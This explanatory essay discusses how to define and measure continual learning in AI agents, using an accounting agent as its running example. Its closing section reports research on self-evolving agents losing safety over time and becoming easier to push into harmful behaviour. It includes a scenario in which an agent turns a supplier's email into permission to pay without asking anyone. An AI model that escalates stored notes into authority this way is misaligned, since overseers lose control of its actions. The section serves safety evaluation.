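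In a test with a stateless control, one copy of the agent keeps its notes from month to month. The control is a second copy that does the same accounts with the same model, software, files and number of attempts, but starts each month without notes. The tester gives both copies a correct ledger at the start of each month so that earlier mistakes don't carry over. Both should run at about the same time so that a software update isn't mistaken for learning.

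A tester can't put a firm's June tasks before its January tasks if the firm's rules changed in March. But if the agent works for several clients, the tester can start with a different client in each run, and can also interleave the clients' tasks as they would arrive in practice. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* includes interleaved sequences because real work rarely has clear boundaries between tasks.

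In **retests of old tasks**, the agent periodically gets invoices from earlier months again, with the expected answers updated where the rules have changed. Testers have to freeze the agent's notes during a retest, or the agent could learn from it. The timing of retests matters because forgetting can be temporary. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* found that neural networks forgot a lot when they started a new task and then recovered. Researchers had probably missed this because they tested only at the end of each task. An accounting agent might likewise do badly in the first days of a new rule and recover by the end of the month.

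Retests can also improve the agent. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, describes software that repeatedly revises an agent to improve it on a series of tasks. The improvements added up only when the process checked whether revisions had broken what already worked. Without these checks, the agents picked up shortcuts that failed on other tasks.

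**Unseen related tasks.** After six months, both copies take the new-client test described earlier. If they need the same number of corrections, the copy with notes has learned only its old clients' rules, though those clients may want nothing more.

**Cost per unit of gain.** The relevant cost is what the experience adds:

(cost with experience − cost of the control) / gain.

Suppose the notes add $30 a month in computing and raise the share of correctly coded invoices from 80 to 92 per cent. Each percentage point of gain then costs $2.50. If the bookkeeper also spends an hour a month writing corrections, at $40 an hour, each point costs $5.83. The figures for Continual Learning Bench in the table above are only a rough guide because they divide the whole cost of a run, not just the added cost, by the gain.

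The Exam's costs show how widely such figures can vary, although they are for revision and not for learning from experience. Allowing a second submission cost an extra $310 with Opus 5, or about $56 for each additional percentage point of levels passed. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, it cost less than $10 for nearly the same improvement, or under $2 a point. Some of the extra money paid for work on levels the agents had not reached before.

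## Which definition serves to judge progress toward capable agents

After a firm has measured how much its agent gains from experience, people can still disagree about whether the agent learns continually, because the four main definitions of continual learning conflict even on simple cases.

### Seven borderline cases

In the older definition, continual learning means learning tasks in sequence without forgetting. In reinforcement learning, it means that the agent never stops learning. The narrow definition requires updating the model's weights from experience in deployment, while the broad one accepts any persistent update during deployment. The table applies each definition as its users normally would. For the older definition, that means learning by training weights, which Hou and colleagues list among the field's unstated assumptions.

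| Case | Tasks in sequence without forgetting | Never stopping learning | Weights updated from deployment | Persistent updates during deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the agent's notes | No | Only if the person counts as part of the agent | No | Yes, in a weak form |
| The agent writes its own notes | No | Yes, if its behaviour never settles | No | Yes |
| The harness keeps one context for six months | No | Yes, if its behaviour never settles | No | Yes |
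| The developer retrains the weights every few hours on all users' work | Yes, if old skills survive | Only if the engineers count as part of the agent | Yes | Yes |
| The developer releases a new model every few months, trained on past logs | Only if training continues from the old model and old skills survive | Only if the engineers count as part of the agent | Disputed | Only if old and new versions count as one agent |
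| The agent has a searchable log that never improves its work | No | Yes, if the log keeps changing its behaviour | No | Yes |
| The agent forgets a client who will not return | No | Yes, if it goes on learning | Yes, if it learned in its weights | Yes |

The definitions lead to different verdicts on notes and long contexts because they differ on where learning can occur. Arize's *What Is Continual Learning?*, a guide from a company that sells AI monitoring tools, accepts that stored corrections and rewritten prompts are useful but excludes them, because storing a correction changes "what the model is given, not what the model is". The broad definition includes them. Neither side puts much weight on who has to write the notes, though a firm would notice that difference at once. At most, the broad definition treats a person's notes as a weaker form of learning, because human effort is slow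 and limited.

A developer can use the same procedure to retrain a model every few hours or to release a new one every few months, yet many people would call only the faster schedule continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes continual learning from the ordinary release cycle using an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. In the ordinary cycle, users work with a fixed CodeBot for months before the developer trains, evaluates and releases a second version. With continual learning, CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Cursor's five-hour rounds fall between the two, because the model learns from very recent work but the developer still tests each version before releasing it.

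*Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, defines continual learning differently. It treats periodic retraining as a series of separate problems, each of which ends when the developer freezes the weights again. A continual learner would decide for itself when and how to update. By this standard, a system that engineers retrain is not a continual learner, even if they shorten the rounds from five months to five hours.

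The searchable log shows the main weakness of the broad definition. It lasts, it grows with every session and the agent can use it, so it counts as a persistent update even if the agent's invoices never become more accurate. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a past correction helps only if the store preserves it, the agent finds it at the right moment, the agent uses it in its reasoning, and the work improves as a result. The paper hypothesises that the least reliable of these steps limits the whole process. Suppose the log preserves every correction and a search finds 90 per cent of those that apply, but the agent follows only a third of what it finds. Then only 30 per cent of the corrections that apply affect the work. A bigger log won't help, and may make things worse because each search has to select from more entries.

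The narrow and older definitions exclude the log, but for the wrong reason, because they would exclude it even if it made the agent twice as accurate.

Forgetting a former client counts as a failure only under the older definition, because the score on an old task falls. Even in that field, some people did not want complete retention. A NeurIPS workshop on continual learning listed resistance to catastrophic forgetting among its aims, but it also listed a system of fixed size that would forget "gracefully" to earn more reward in the future.

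An agent should not forget everything connected with the client, either. The client's budget codes are useless now, but the agent may have learned from the same accounts how to treat import duties, which other clients also pay. When nobody knows whether a record will be useful again, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends archiving it rather than deleting it, provided the agent is allowed to keep it. Summaries and procedures that the agent derived from a record still reflect it after the record is deleted, so removing the client's file may not be enough if the client demands deletion.

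### Five criteria and four definitions

A definition for judging progress toward capable agents should meet five criteria:

- It separates systems that differ in practice, such as an agent that writes useful notes and one that needs a person to write them.
- People outside the developer can test whether a system meets it.
- It does not favour a mechanism, so an agent that learns a job through notes gets the same credit as one that learns it through weights.
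- A system cannot meet it trivially.
- It tracks what the argument about experienced workers needs, which is work that gets better over months and help from earlier work with new problems.

The **narrow definition** is most useful as the name of an unsolved problem. Developers still lack a reliable way to use one customer's daily work to improve a model's weights without damaging its existing abilities. Transformer reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning in this sense as a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. Researchers can also focus better on a target this specific than on a general wish for agents that improve.

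The narrow definition, which requires a change to the weights, is a poor measure of progress. A customer who sees an agent improve can't tell whether its weights or its notes have changed, and a tiny change to the weights satisfies the definition even if the agent's work gets no better. The definition also counts only one mechanism. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stresses that a model with external memory stays frozen, but finds it plausible that such memory, with scaling and better training, will suffice for any practical purpose. If it does, someone who used the narrow definition would miss the progress.

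The older definition helps catch losses that nobody is looking for. Arize points out that tracking forgetting requires keeping old tests long after the training data are gone. An outsider can run these tests on any agent, however it learns, so the definition's focus on weights is easy to drop. The field is already moving that way. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on a recent seminar, lists new uses of memory among promising research directions.

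Backward transfer, the usual measure of forgetting, can miss a loss. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated a deployed driving planner, the software that decides how a self-driving car moves, by training it on logs of real driving, one group of traffic situations at a time. Across 12 runs, a driving score had already dropped by the time the planner finished learning, and it stayed low. Backward transfer showed no detectable change because it compares the final score with the score just after learning, not with the score of the version in use before the update. If an update lowers a score from 90 to 84 and the score then stays at 84, backward transfer is zero.

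The older definition is also a weak test of improvement, since a frozen agent can score perfectly on retention. *Deep Continual Learning*, a report by Tuytelaars, Liu and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, records a working group's view that it is "especially easy to cheat" in continual learning unless researchers specify the test precisely. At the same seminar, Christopher Kanan argued that continual learning involves much more than catastrophic forgetting. Another group wanted measures of practical benefit, such as savings in computing time and energy.

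Only the **reinforcement learning definition** addresses whether an agent needs to keep learning at all. A firm whose rules change every month would gain from paying for further learning, but one whose suppliers and rules never change would not. Before choosing a product, a firm can ask which is true of its own work. The definition is a poor test of the agent itself, because no finite trial can show whether an agent meets it, and an agent can meet it without improving. An experienced employee who has mastered a stable job may not meet it.

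The **broad definition** fits the products that people use. It covers instruction files, agents' own notes and retrained weights equally, and an outsider can often test for it by checking whether past work affects later sessions. Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish an agent that has saved one line about the cleaning company from one that has learned the whole job. People who use this definition also grade how well an agent learns, which suggests that the grades are more informative than the definition.

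### Reporting a profile

A tester could report how well an agent learns continually, rather than only whether it does, by measuring five things: gain, retention, transfer, use of resources and how much human help the agent needs. Some benchmarks already do part of this. *SEA-Eval* (2026) profiles five agents by success rate, token use, transfer, stability and retention. One agent used 68 per cent fewer tokens on identical tasks by the third run, a kind of learning that a benchmark measuring only success would miss.

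A profile can also change which system looks best. Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard ranks twelve systems by reward. The memory system Mem0 with GPT-5.4 is fifth, but only two systems gained more from experience than it did.

The entries have to appear together because each can mislead alone. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026), which trains language models on research papers, defines retention as the share of a positive gain that survives later updates. An agent that gains one point and keeps it has a retention of 100 per cent, while an agent that gains 20 points and keeps 15 has a retention of 75 per cent. If an agent gains nothing, its retention is undefined.

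An agent's gain also depends on how much help it receives. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as its control when told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when given corrections. With the minimal feedback, it had an 88 per cent chance of repeating a success on its next attempt at the same task. A person can give a yes or no in seconds, so minimal feedback may be preferable despite the smaller gain. However, the benchmark's feedback was always right, whereas a busy bookkeeper would sometimes make mistakes.

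The firm might compare three arrangements for the accounting agent. The bookkeeper could write all the notes, the agent could write them from her corrections, or the developer could train a small set of additional weights for the firm every month. The figures are invented, though those for the agent that writes its own notes match the earlier cost example.

| | Bookkeeper writes notes | Agent writes notes | Trained additional weights |
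|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in month six (percentage points) | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Retention of an early gain | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Transfer: corrections saved with a new client, out of 40 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Added computing cost per month | $10 | $30 | $200 |
| Bookkeeper's time per month | 4 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The tester measures retention by comparing the agent with its stateless control twice on the same kind of invoice. If the agent scores 20 points higher than the control just after a correction and 15 points higher in month six, it has retained 75 per cent of the gain. The tester should also report how many other updates the agent received between the two tests, and leave out rules that no longer apply.

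At $40 an hour for the bookkeeper's time, each point of gain costs about $12 a month if she writes the notes, $6 if the agent writes them and $28 with additional weights, so a firm with a fixed set of clients should let the agent write its own notes. The additional weights save seven more corrections with each new client. If a correction takes five minutes, those seven are worth about $23, and the firm would need nine new clients a month to recover the extra $210. A yes-or-no definition of continual learning could not have helped the firm make this choice.

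The profile still lacks an entry for adaptation, which matters in accounting because rules change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests measuring how long an agent takes to notice a change, how many steps it needs to recover, how long it keeps making errors based on outdated information, and what else gets worse in the meantime. After the warehouse closes, the entry might list three wrong postings over two months and no new errors with other suppliers.

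The main objection to profiles is that a set of numbers doesn't show when the problem is solved, so it can't be used to check a forecast that continual learning will arrive by a certain year. A company can also advertise whichever number looks best. The tiers in *Continual Learning Exam* do give a definite answer, but they don't measure how well the work gets done.

Testers can answer part of the objection by choosing a baseline and a threshold in advance. Li and colleagues measure a planner in several ways, but still reach one of three verdicts on its release by comparing it with the deployed version. A firm could judge an update to its accounting agent in a similar way. It would install the update if the agent did better on new work and no worse on old work, reject it if the agent did worse on old work, and otherwise keep testing.

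This settles whether to install an update, but calling continual learning "solved" requires a comparison with humans. An agent could count as having learned the firm's accounts if its profile matched that of a new bookkeeper over the same six months, with no more help from colleagues. Such comparisons are still scarce. Asawa and colleagues say on their project page that human baselines for some of their tasks are in progress. Even with good baselines, each result would apply to only one job. Agents might match new bookkeepers years before they matched new video editors, so anyone forecasting that continual learning will be "solved" would have to say for which job.

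### Why a test before release goes out of date

After six months of learning from users, CodeBot is no longer the system that safety evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model's learned refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so new learning could overwrite it too. At present, developers can do their safety work after the rest of training, and using the model doesn't change its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the risk as losing this "last-mover advantage".

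The Oxford example concerns only weights, but an agent with fixed weights can also become less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents that stored experience only from harmless tasks, in a simulated household and on the web. Every 20 steps in the household, the researchers tried to make the agents behave harmfully and measured how often this worked. The success rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

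An agent can become more useful and less safe at the same time. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had changed themselves without retraining completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, while unchanged agents completed 35.7 per cent. In 3,435 attempts each, the changed agents had 1,105 safety failures and the unchanged agents had 833. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so these figures do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary work. But they show that a dangerous change could look like pure progress in a profile without a safety entry.

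The broad definition is easy to meet, which is an advantage for evaluators. They need to know about any lasting change that could affect behaviour, including a notes file or a log that never improves the work.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can gradually give stored information more authority. The agent may treat an observation as evidence, then as an instruction, then as a standing procedure and finally as permission to use a tool. Suppose a supplier writes in an email that its invoices are always approved in advance. The accounting agent saves this as a fact in March, follows it as a rule in April and by June pays the supplier without asking anyone. The survey recommends checking safety when the agent's stored state changes and again when the agent uses that state. A check in March might have missed the problem, because the note only recorded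 what the supplier had written.

Checks made when an agent changes are also an unreliable guide to its ordinary performance. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that these checks agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56 per cent of the time. Accepting fewer changes led to fewer observed setbacks but did not make the checks more accurate. After a rule change, rejecting an update can leave the agent with an obsolete rule.

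*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single fixed model. Its slides, *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), add that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and describe a possible future in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that keeps learning about its business.

Regulation can go out of date in the same way. An article in Lawfare considers a model that passes an audit of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory then uses it in a way that slowly increases its abilities, or a user permanently weakens its safeguards, perhaps by accident. Rules based on what the model could do when it went on sale might not cover either change.
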